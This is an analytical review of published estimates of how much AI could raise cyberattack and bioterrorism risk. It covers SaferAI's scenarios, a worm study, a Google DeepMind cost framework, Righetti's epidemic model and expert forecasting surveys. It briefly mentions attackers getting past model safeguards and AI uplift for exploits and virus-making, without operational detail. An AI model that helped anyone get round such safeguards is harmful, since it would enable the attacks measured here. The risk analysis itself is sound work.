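A model's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of human experts, but only if readers know who the experts were. Developers have claimed that models scored "above human average" without saying which humans. STREAM therefore asks for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's. It asks developers that have no human comparison to explain why and offer another kind of comparison.

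In an example that McCaslin and colleagues made up for the standard, fifteen experts score 62% on average (95% confidence interval 52% to 72%). The model averages 47% over ten runs (interval 42% to 53%) but scores 69% in its best run. These details matter because a developer could truthfully report from the same results that the model is worse than experts on average or that it has beaten the average expert. The best run may be more relevant if a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, but an attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones may not know which run to trust.

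When there are too many answers for experts to mark, testers often use an AI model as the judge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with three specialists in chemical and biological safety. The specialists marked 50 conversations for how well a model resisted attempts to extract dangerous help, and 50 answers for how useful they would be to someone planning harm. The judge's rankings were broadly similar to those from the specialists' average marks, with agreement of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmfulness, where 1 means identical rankings.

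The judge's scores were much too high, however, by 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for harmfulness. It therefore rated the models as more resistant, and their answers as more harmful, than the specialists did. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct this, because the size of the gap varied. In the resistance test, it was 17 points for conversations that the judge called safe and 40 for those it called unsafe.

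Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A ranking can't show whether a model meets a limit on acceptable risk. If a regulator required an average resistance score of 70, the same 50 conversations would pass with the judge's average of 83 but fail with the specialists' average of 59.

### Dollars, multiples and probabilities

Researchers can also express harm in several units. Halstead and Righetti, for example, estimated the extra damage from computer worms in dollars and as a multiple of the baseline. They also asked for the probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026, and the median estimate roughly tripled if AI made the attack code much easier to write.

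SaferAI presents its main results as multiples of the baseline. Shared errors cancel out in a multiple, but so does the size of the harm. These two types of attack are invented:

| Type of attack | Annual loss without AI | Multiple | Annual loss with AI | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | $2 million | 5 | $10 million | $8 million |
| Common | $1 billion | 1.2 | $1.2 billion | $200 million |

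AI increases the rare attack by a much larger multiple, but its effect on the common attack costs 25 times as much. The two multiples average 3.1, while the total loss is multiplied by only 1.21. A defender who prioritized the largest multiple could spend the whole budget on the rare attack, which accounts for only 4% of the loss AI adds.

Multiples are also unstable when the baseline is small and uncertain. If the loss from the rare attack with AI is $10 million but the baseline could be anything from $1 million to $4 million, the multiple ranges from 10 to 2.5. The added loss varies much less, from $9 million to $6 million. For a new kind of attack, there may be no multiple, because the baseline is zero if nobody attempts it today. SaferAI gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The analyst can still estimate the loss in dollars,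 but has to guess how many people would try.

Expected loss in dollars doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from frequent small losses with the same average. SaferAI notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. This measure draws attention to disasters but doesn't show how far they exceed the threshold. If the threshold is below $10 billion, a 2% chance of a $10 billion attack counts the same as a 2% chance of a $100 billion attack, although the expected losses are $200 million and $2 billion.

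### Harm that isn't money

SaferAI acknowledges that cyberattacks can injure or kill people, but it counts only economic harm, in dollars, to keep its scenarios consistent. Halstead and Righetti also count only economic damage, such as lost revenue and the cost of repairs. They leave out effects on health and international politics because these are harder to quantify and because studying them would rely more on classified information. Counting only economic damage is reasonable for one study, but it can make some attacks look almost harmless. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did relatively little economic damage but may have had important political effects. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, a foreign state steals missile and aircraft designs, and a dollar estimate can hardly capture how that might affect a war.

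Deaths are easier to convert because governments already weigh lives against money when they decide, for example, whether to build a safer road junction. A common measure is the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose a ransomware attack on a hospital causes $20 million of economic damage and three deaths. At $10 million per death, the total harm is $50 million, so an estimate of economic damage alone would leave out more than half of it.

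The method is less convincing for catastrophes. At the same rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, but the amount people will pay for slightly safer roads is weak evidence of how bad it would be for a society to lose that many people at once. Richer people can also pay more to avoid a risk, so the method gives their lives a higher value unless the analyst uses one figure for everybody.

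The case for a single unit is that people have to compare and add risks anyway. A government with one budget must choose between protecting hospitals and preventing invoice fraud, even if it refuses to put a price on lives. If analysts add up only the economic damage, deaths count as zero. A common unit also exposes disagreements. According to Halstead and Righetti, a California law uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, whereas OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

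Jin and colleagues decline to combine their measures of a model's knowledge, resistance and harmfulness into one score, because the measures are in unrelated units and their sum would be meaningless. Deaths and dollars can be combined, however, because people regularly trade small risks of death for money. Analysts could publish the two figures separately, then give a total and state the dollar value it assigns to a life, so that a reader who prefers another value, such as $5 million or $20 million, can recalculate it. Political harm is better described in words beside the total, because any dollar value assigned to it would be close to arbitrary.

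Adding harm estimates together can count the same losses twice, even when all the figures are in dollars. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them, and much of the damage comes later, when the buyers use them in ransomware attacks. SaferAI includes an estimate of that later damage, so anyone who adds this scenario to a separate estimate for ransomware has to check that the two don't overlap.

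## What do the published models say about cyberattacks?

Two of the most detailed estimates of how much harm AI could add to cyberattacks come from SaferAI, which modelled nine kinds of attack in December 2025, and from Halstead and Righetti, who studied computer worms for the research organisation GovAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead examined how much AI might reduce an attacker's costs. All three groups expect AI to help attackers, but they measured such different things that nobody can add their results together or easily use one to check another.

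### Five levels of attacker

Like Halstead and Righetti, SaferAI uses RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC), which ranks operations by the people, time and money behind them. The numbers of attackers below are uncertain because they come from Halstead and Righetti's small survey.

| Level | Resources for one operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
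| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion | The US, China and Russia | About 5 |

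Attackers at the lower levels are so numerous that a small change in their abilities could matter a great deal. If AI allowed one in 100 OC2 hackers to work like an OC3 group, that would add 100 to 1,000 attackers at that level, about as many as there are now. AI can hardly increase the number of OC5 attackers, because few states have the resources. It could only make their attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging.

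### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares three levels of AI capability. In the baseline, attackers have no AI that can solve even the easiest benchmark task SaferAI used. In the "state of the art" setting, every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted use of AI as good as the best of late 2025. In the "saturated" setting, the AI can reliably solve the hardest task SaferAI selected from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

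| Level | Attack | Target | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Fraud with altered invoices | Small companies, regional banks | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Small organisations with valuable data | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Higher |
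| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of electricity supply | Regional utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of electricity supply | Utility serving several states | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large weapons and aerospace company | Lower |

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of these scenarios, ransomware against small companies. An AI model simulated the experts for the other eight.

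The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and estimates were higher still in the saturated setting. The count of seven is not very informative, because SaferAI had chosen scenarios in which it expected AI to help. Invoice fraud had the largest increase, and the simulated experts explained that existing AI could research victims and write personalised emails. For the attack on the larger utility, they thought the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They expected an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks to give that help.

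SaferAI found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill level and the size of the increase. Its results therefore support neither the common claim that AI mainly helps amateurs nor the opposite claim that only experts can use it well.

The late-2025 setting is already out of date. It assumes an AI that solves about half of Cybench but only five BountyBench tasks. This probably understated what AI could do even in late 2025, because the public BountyBench leaderboard did not include the newest models. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The saturated setting may therefore be closer to today's best models, at least for attackers who can get past their safeguards. Anyone using SaferAI's results should first check the latest scores on both benchmarks. A near-perfect Cybench score alone would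 not justify choosing the saturated setting, because SaferAI uses BountyBench for the risk factors that depend most on exploiting real software.

### Why AI appeared to make two attacks less dangerous

Risk appeared to fall in two cases, ransomware against large companies and espionage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. But they also acknowledged that a leading state's hackers could probably limit such problems, which makes a fall in espionage risk harder to believe.

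The simulated experts' narrower, more symmetrical ranges also account for part of the falls, and their effect can be large. Suppose that without AI an attack most likely causes $3 million of damage but could cause anything from $1 million to $11 million. SaferAI's formula for quantities gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert that estimates the damage with AI keeps the most likely value at $3 million but gives a range of $2 million to $4 million, the average drops to $3 million. It falls by a quarter without any judgement that AI would reduce the damage. If the averages for the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker also fell by a quarter, the expected loss would fall by 58%.

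*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports the same problem in three other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed its effect. Some of the seven estimated increases may therefore be too small.

### More attacks, better attacks or bigger targets?

None of the four main risk factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) was consistently the most important. Late-2025 AI raised the chance of success in seven scenarios, but not in espionage or data theft with bought passwords. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most to the change in risk. The simulated experts thought attackers would hold back because they would lack the infrastructure and because more attacks would draw more police attention.

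The human experts had a similar debate about ransomware. Some expected AI to speed up the slow technical work enough for each group to attack far more often, while others doubted that groups would want the extra risk. They also disagreed about newcomers, with some arguing that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known operation, asked new members for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the name behind it. Others thought that new groups could start without such backing, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. These disagreements are about criminals' incentives, so better benchmarks would not settle them.

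SaferAI included two pairs of scenarios to see whether AI would lead attackers to choose larger, better-defended targets. For ransomware, it found little sign of this. The estimated numbers of attackers and successful attacks rose much more for small companies than for large ones. However, human experts estimated only the small-company scenario of the two, and they tended to predict much larger increases in quantities than the simulated experts did, so some of the difference may come from who answered the questions.

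The comparison between electricity companies is fairer because simulated experts estimated both scenarios. The number of attackers targeting larger utilities grew relative to the number targeting smaller ones, but successful attacks on larger utilities increased less. If this is right, AI would encourage more ambitious attacks without making them succeed as often as attacks on easier targets.

### Wider uncertainty at higher capability

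In almost every scenario, the range of possible losses was wider when the AI was more capable. Some of this is arithmetic, because if every possible loss triples, the gap between the highest and lowest also triples, even if the experts are no less certain.

SaferAI removed this effect for the small-company ransomware scenario by rescaling each distribution so that the middle half of its values had the same width. The human experts' distributions still had longer tails as AI improved, so they considered extreme losses more plausible relative to ordinary ones. This makes sense because they had seen what the AI of 2025 could do but had to imagine the saturated setting. The simulated experts showed no such pattern and were most certain about late-2025 AI. Their ranges for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too narrow at high capability.

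SaferAI also found that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Better data on just one of them, such as the number of attackers, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

### Why the worm study focuses on one skill

None of SaferAI's scenarios involves a data-damaging worm. Halstead and Righetti chose this attack partly because they think most attackers are held back by one difficulty, developing what they call elite exploits. These work without any action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control of a computer, and affect software used on more than 10 million systems. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much broader range of skills, so improving any one skill would matter less.

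Some of the evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Earlier history suggests that plenty of people would be willing to release such worms. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. The survey's respondents also broadly agreed that developing elite exploits is much harder than the other work involved, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

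But although anyone could obtain the exploits published in the leak, states carried out the recent major worm attacks. Something other than the lack of an exploit may therefore have held individual hackers back. On the other hand, software companies can repair a flaw once it becomes public, whereas AI could keep finding new ones.

### What the survey asked

Respondents compared a future in which AI stopped improving with one in which it greatly helped hackers. In the second future, a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 found that access to the best AI models enabled 25% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. That would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, based on the survey's figures for the number of OC2 hackers. By default, respondents assumed that developers had released the models as open weights without safeguards.

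The risk model multiplies each attacker class's capability by its willingness to attack, which gives a probability for that class. It then combines the five probabilities:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

If two classes had a 10% and a 20% chance of attacking and the others had none, the chance of at least one attack would be 28%. If an attack caused $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $2.8 billion a year. The risk model counts only the first major attack, so the expected loss cannot exceed the damage from one attack, however many people gain the ability. It also leaves out any benefit that defenders get from AI.

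Treating a whole class as one attacker can make the estimate too low. Suppose a quarter of 10,000 hackers can write an elite exploit, and each of the 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to use one. At least one of the 10,000 is almost certainly willing, so multiplying the 25% for capability by the near-100% for willingness gives about 25%. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 2,500 capable hackers is willing. Halstead and Righetti assumed equal ability within each class to keep the analysis simple, and say that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

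### How far the worm estimates agree

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered in mid-2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round around the end of the year. With only four experts in the second round, their median is the average of the middle two answers.

The risk model put the increase in damage from the first major attack at roughly $1–10 billion a year. The median direct estimate, which covered damage from all such worms, rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The study summarises the direct estimates as a three- to fivefold rise in risk.

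Halstead and Righetti report that their own estimates, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's were generally of the same order of magnitude. For the risk model, some of this agreement was built in, because Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure and respondents estimated only capability and willingness. Respondents had also read a background report, which may have brought their answers closer together, although it left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities. Estimates differed much more on how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers were. People whose inputs differ can still reach similar totals if the differences cancel out, so agreement on the total is weak evidence that any of them understands the risk correctly.

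The direct estimates also imply a high risk even if AI stops improving. If damage rises two- to fivefold and reaches tens of billions of dollars a year, it must start at several billion. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused only about $0.4 billion of damage a year, averaged over 1998 to 2025. The respondents may have been right to go well above this, since Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage. One such attack every 25 years would cost an average of $4 billion a year. But if respondents overestimated the starting risk, the estimate of the damage AI adds would be too high even if the multiple were correct.

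When Halstead and Righetti published the study in 2026, they did not think the condition in their survey had been met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet the condition.

### Measuring what an attack costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. The Google DeepMind team proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, and compares this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven types of attack.

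For 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how much work each phase would take a Google cybersecurity specialist of median skill without AI. Any phase estimated to take at least 10% of the total resources counted as a bottleneck.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 36% | 9 |
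| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing the software | 3% | 2 |

Even if AI made preparing the tools free, the average cost would fall by only 36%. If it cut the cost of both preparation and research by 90%, the total would fall by about half. For the total to fall much further, AI would have to help with most of the phases. However, the experts were estimating the work of a Google specialist. A hobbyist may be unable to prepare the tools at any price, so AI that prepared them could enable an attack the hobbyist couldn't otherwise carry out.

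With only 13 attacks, one unusual case can have a large effect. The final phase costs $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40% of tasks that involved avoiding detection or identification, but only 6% of those involving exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time would mainly let them work faster and on a larger scale.

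The framework calls for a score that reflects how much time, skill and effort AI saves, but the published test results are mostly success rates, which are a poor substitute. A 40% success rate might save an attacker a lot of work if failed attempts don't matter, but very little if an expert has to check every answer.

Even an accurate measure of cost would not show how much more harm to expect. Suppose an attack costs $500,000 and brings in $400,000 on average, so a criminal has no financial reason to attempt it. If AI cuts the cost by 10%, to $450,000, the attack still loses money, but a 30% cut, to $350,000, makes it profitable and could attract many new attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues don't estimate how attackers would respond, so they give no figure for added harm.

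### Why the results are hard to compare

| | SaferAI | Halstead and Righetti | Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Nine scenarios | Worms that damage data | Seven attack types |
| Starting point | No useful AI | No improvement on the AI of 2025 | A Google specialist without AI |
| AI considered | AI with given benchmark scores | AI that lets a quarter of OC2 hackers write elite exploits | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
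| Main result | Yearly loss as a multiple of the baseline | Added yearly loss from the first attack, plus direct estimates | Success rates on challenges |

The multiples have different starting points, and that alone means they can't be compared directly. If AI had already doubled the risk from worms by 2025, a further tripling would be a threefold rise by Halstead and Righetti's measure but a sixfold rise by SaferAI's.

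All three groups expect the risk to depend heavily on whether AI can overcome a few difficult steps. They are less clear about which steps these are, partly because they divide attacks differently. Halstead and Righetti consider developing an exploit the hardest part. In the Google DeepMind study, this work probably falls mostly under preparing the attack tools, which is also the largest cost. But SaferAI sometimes assumes that attackers always succeed at preparing their resources and researching the target, the two most common bottlenecks in the Google DeepMind study. Any help from AI with these steps then has to appear elsewhere in SaferAI's risk model, for example as more attempts or a better chance of getting into a network. SaferAI's rankings of the steps that AI makes easier can therefore leave out the ones the other two groups worry about most.

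The three groups are also not fully independent. SaferAI used the Google DeepMind team's list of attack types as a starting point for its scenarios. The security researcher Omer Nevo co-wrote SaferAI's study, gave feedback or advice on the worm study, and helped the Google DeepMind team get access to its test challenges. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the groups may have overlooked some of the same things.

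An uplift trial could directly test the assumption behind the worm estimates by giving professional hackers an AI model for three months and counting how many develop an elite exploit. SaferAI's benchmarks and the Google DeepMind team's challenges can't show whether a quarter of them would succeed, because they test what an AI model can do by itself.

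## What do the published models say about biological attacks?

Researchers have almost no biological attacks to count, whereas they can start with incident reports when they estimate the damage from cybercrime. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so researchers have to estimate even the baseline risk from indirect evidence.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) attempts an estimate anyway. Righetti, a GovAI researcher who also co-wrote the worm study, asks how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He leaves out states and well-funded groups, partly because some of them may already be able to start one, in which case AI would change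 less. He also leaves out agents that don't spread from person to person. By one count he cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, whereas an epidemic could kill millions.

His risk model multiplies six factors:

number of people × success in the laboratory × success outside it × willingness to attack × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic.

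He estimates the first four separately for biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience, for science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and for everyone else with enough money to try.

### Building an estimate from a few cases

Only the number of people comes from good statistics. Universities record how many degrees they award, and Righetti scales up the American figures to cover the world. For the other factors, he combines case studies of past plots, expert judgement and reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with known outcomes.

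The third factor shows how he uses them. Someone who could make a virus under ideal conditions might still bungle the attack or get caught. To estimate how often that happens, he looks at people who attempted other difficult crimes:

| Reference class | Successes | Rate | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 2 of 32 | 6% | Lower bound, since presidents are heavily guarded |
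| Individuals trying to obtain a biological weapon | 10 of 48 | 21% | Rough estimate |
| Terrorists trying to obtain any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | 263 of 581 | 45% | Rough estimate |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% | Upper bound, since the thieves were better resourced |

None of these crimes is much like starting an epidemic, and their success rates differ by a factor of 13, but they do rule out some extreme answers. For example, it would be odd to assume that lone attackers almost never make mistakes when terrorists often do. Righetti then adjusts the success rate upwards, because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average terrorist. SaferAI makes the same allowance by asking experts to imagine attackers who have already completed the earlier steps.

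Experts disagreed most sharply about the laboratory work. Some of those he interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. He settled on 1% for science graduates and 20% for PhD biologists.

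Most would-be attackers also give up. He estimates from past plots and a survey that about a third of those who put in one month of work continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The survey's median answers imply that 85% of the science graduates who would succeed today would put in at least six months. An AI model that only sped up these people's work would add little to the total. To make a large difference, it would have to help people succeed who would otherwise quit.

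He assumes a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. This figure rests largely on private conversations with experts, and he withholds much of the reasoning because it is sensitive. That is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the main argument for putting numbers on risk, which is that readers can check the assumptions. He estimates deaths per epidemic from the record of natural pandemics, with a central value of 2.5 million. The average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Most of the distributions he compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but these fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

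### How many people would try?

Willingness is the factor with the least evidence. One database lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom apparently had a science degree. Righetti had to judge which of them might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. He estimated about two such cases among science graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people per year.

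A rate based on two cases in 30 years is very uncertain because of chance alone. Two cases are compatible with a true average of about 0.4 to 6.3 per 30 years (a 90% interval). Counting one more person as a potential epidemic terrorist would also raise the estimate by half.

The public record may be badly incomplete too. About eight incidents involving ricin, a poison, are publicly known in the United States this century. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, over 30 times the rate the public cases suggest. Police don't always publicise plots they stop, and some would-be attackers abandon their plans before anyone notices. Terrorist attacks also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported biological attack could inspire imitators.

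His second reference class is attempts to assassinate US presidents, which suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million. His final estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the rates from the two classes. He uses 0.3 per million for PhD biologists because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, for example, was an anthrax researcher. For both groups, his 90% range runs from a tenth of the central value to ten times it.

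### The result, and what drives it

In the AI scenario, a trial finds that 11% of science graduates can make the virus within three months, instead of 1%, and AI also helps people plan a satisfactory attack. These are the central values for the first four factors:

| Group | People | Laboratory success, without → with AI | Success outside the laboratory | Attempts per million per year, without → with AI |
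|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Success outside the laboratory stays the same even though AI helps with planning. Righetti assumes that this help cancels out against a second effect: once the laboratory work is easier, the people who get through it are less exceptional. (His own table labels these percentages as the share of attackers who would be stopped, but the calculation uses them as success rates.)

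A Monte Carlo simulation gives these medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The expected frequency of an epidemic rises from about once in 670 years to about once in 95. These figures assume that nobody takes new precautions. He estimates that if AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 because each epidemic would be deadlier.

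The estimates of deaths are medians. The means are well above them because of a small chance of an enormous epidemic. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, ranges this wide imply a mean roughly four times the median. A government needs the mean to compare the cost of safeguards with the deaths they would prevent.

The headline is also about more than the 10-point rise in science graduates' success, because the scenario changes several other factors. Multiplying the central values by hand gives 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, close to the simulated medians, so it is easy to see what each change contributes:

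| Factors changed | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success of science graduates only | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success of all three groups | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success of all groups, and willingness | 1.14% |

The trial result by itself roughly triples the estimated risk. The sevenfold rise also assumes that AI helps the other groups and makes people without a PhD more willing to attempt an attack. Both assumptions are plausible, since an AI model that can teach a science graduate could probably teach others, and people may be more willing to try something that is likely to work. But no trial of laboratory skills would measure the change in willingness. Leaving willingness at its baseline reduces the final estimate from 1.14% to 0.69%.

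Even the tripling may be too high. Righetti applies the ten-point gain for volunteers in a three-month trial directly to real attackers, although he expects only a third of attackers who put in a month to continue for three months. If the gain applied only to that third, the chance would rise to 0.26% instead of 0.47%. Another inconsistency lowers his estimate. His text says he raised the chance of success outside the laboratory to 50% for people without a PhD, but his table uses 26%. With 50%, the full scenario would give about 2.0%.

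### Eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and entered their own values for every factor. Their combined median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the annual chance of an epidemic, and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths. Righetti describes this as broadly similar to his own result, which is accurate given how wide the ranges are.

The six experts nevertheless saw a much smaller effect of AI. Their median for expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. Subtracting medians is a crude way to measure the increase, especially with six people, but the gap between their increase and his is easy to miss when comparing only totals. The experts had read his reasoning and numbers first, which would tend to bring their answers closer to his. Some of their ranges still didn't overlap with each other.

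### A survey of 68 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger study from 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) It asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert's answers included these:

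| Condition | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require developers to keep the most capable models proprietary and protect them against users who try to get around their restrictions. They would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about 90% of the added risk in the experts' estimates. No single AI company could achieve this reduction, because the estimate assumes that nobody releases a comparable open-weight model and that major economies regulate suppliers of synthetic genetic material. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured layers of defence, including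 preparations that limit the harm if prevention fails.

It is strange that a good score on a written test raised the estimate more than actual success by half of all non-experts in making a virus did, since the test is at most a sign of the ability that matters. Perhaps experts took the test result to mean that AI was also good at many other things, or the gap may just be noise in a small sample. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may also include the effect of later models, because an expert who learns that AI reached some level by early 2026 may conclude that progress is fast and expect much more capable models by 2028. This matters because OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, and a reader might conclude that this model alone had multiplied the risk by five.

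The survey's baseline is twice Righetti's, but the two cover different events. The survey includes epidemics caused by anyone, not just lone attackers, and counts only those with more than 100,000 deaths. The baselines are also not independent, because Righetti used answers from the survey as evidence for several of his factors and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

A forum post, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, argues that the survey should not change readers' views much. Of about 1,500 experts invited, 46 completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. The questionnaire took 5 to 15 hours, so, as with SaferAI's panel, those who took part may differ from those who declined. The objection is fair for the 0.3% baseline but weaker for the comparison between conditions, because the same people answered every question. However, worried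 experts might also expect AI to make a larger difference.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that AI mostly provides information, whereas making a weapon also takes practical skill, materials and luck. Early research gave them some support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reviewed the existing studies and found them immature, often speculative, or unclear about their methods. In one of the better studies, a RAND exercise, teams with a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

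That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence at the time, but a small study that finds no significant difference can't rule out a moderate one, and the models it tested are long out of date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level when they used AI. Those tasks were done on a computer, so the result doesn't settle the sceptics' point about practical skill.

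Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the necessary knowledge and a 1% chance of managing the practical work. The chance of doing both is 0.5%. An AI model that supplied all the knowledge would double this to 1%, although the difficulty of the practical work would keep the total low. The easier the knowledge was to find without AI, the smaller this increase would be. If AI also raised the chance of practical success to 5%, the total would reach 5%, ten times the original figure.

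Righetti's scenario assumes success in a real laboratory, so an AI model that only answered questions well would not meet his condition. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will meet the condition soon, but it does not affect his estimate of the consequences. It applies more strongly to the survey, because one of the survey's highest estimates is based on a written test.

Anterola and colleagues accept that practical barriers still hold attackers back. AI models have reached the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but their measured effect on the whole task remains low and uncertain. The paper warns that automated laboratories and specialised design software are weakening these barriers, so the reassurance is temporary and someone needs to keep checking whether the barriers still hold.

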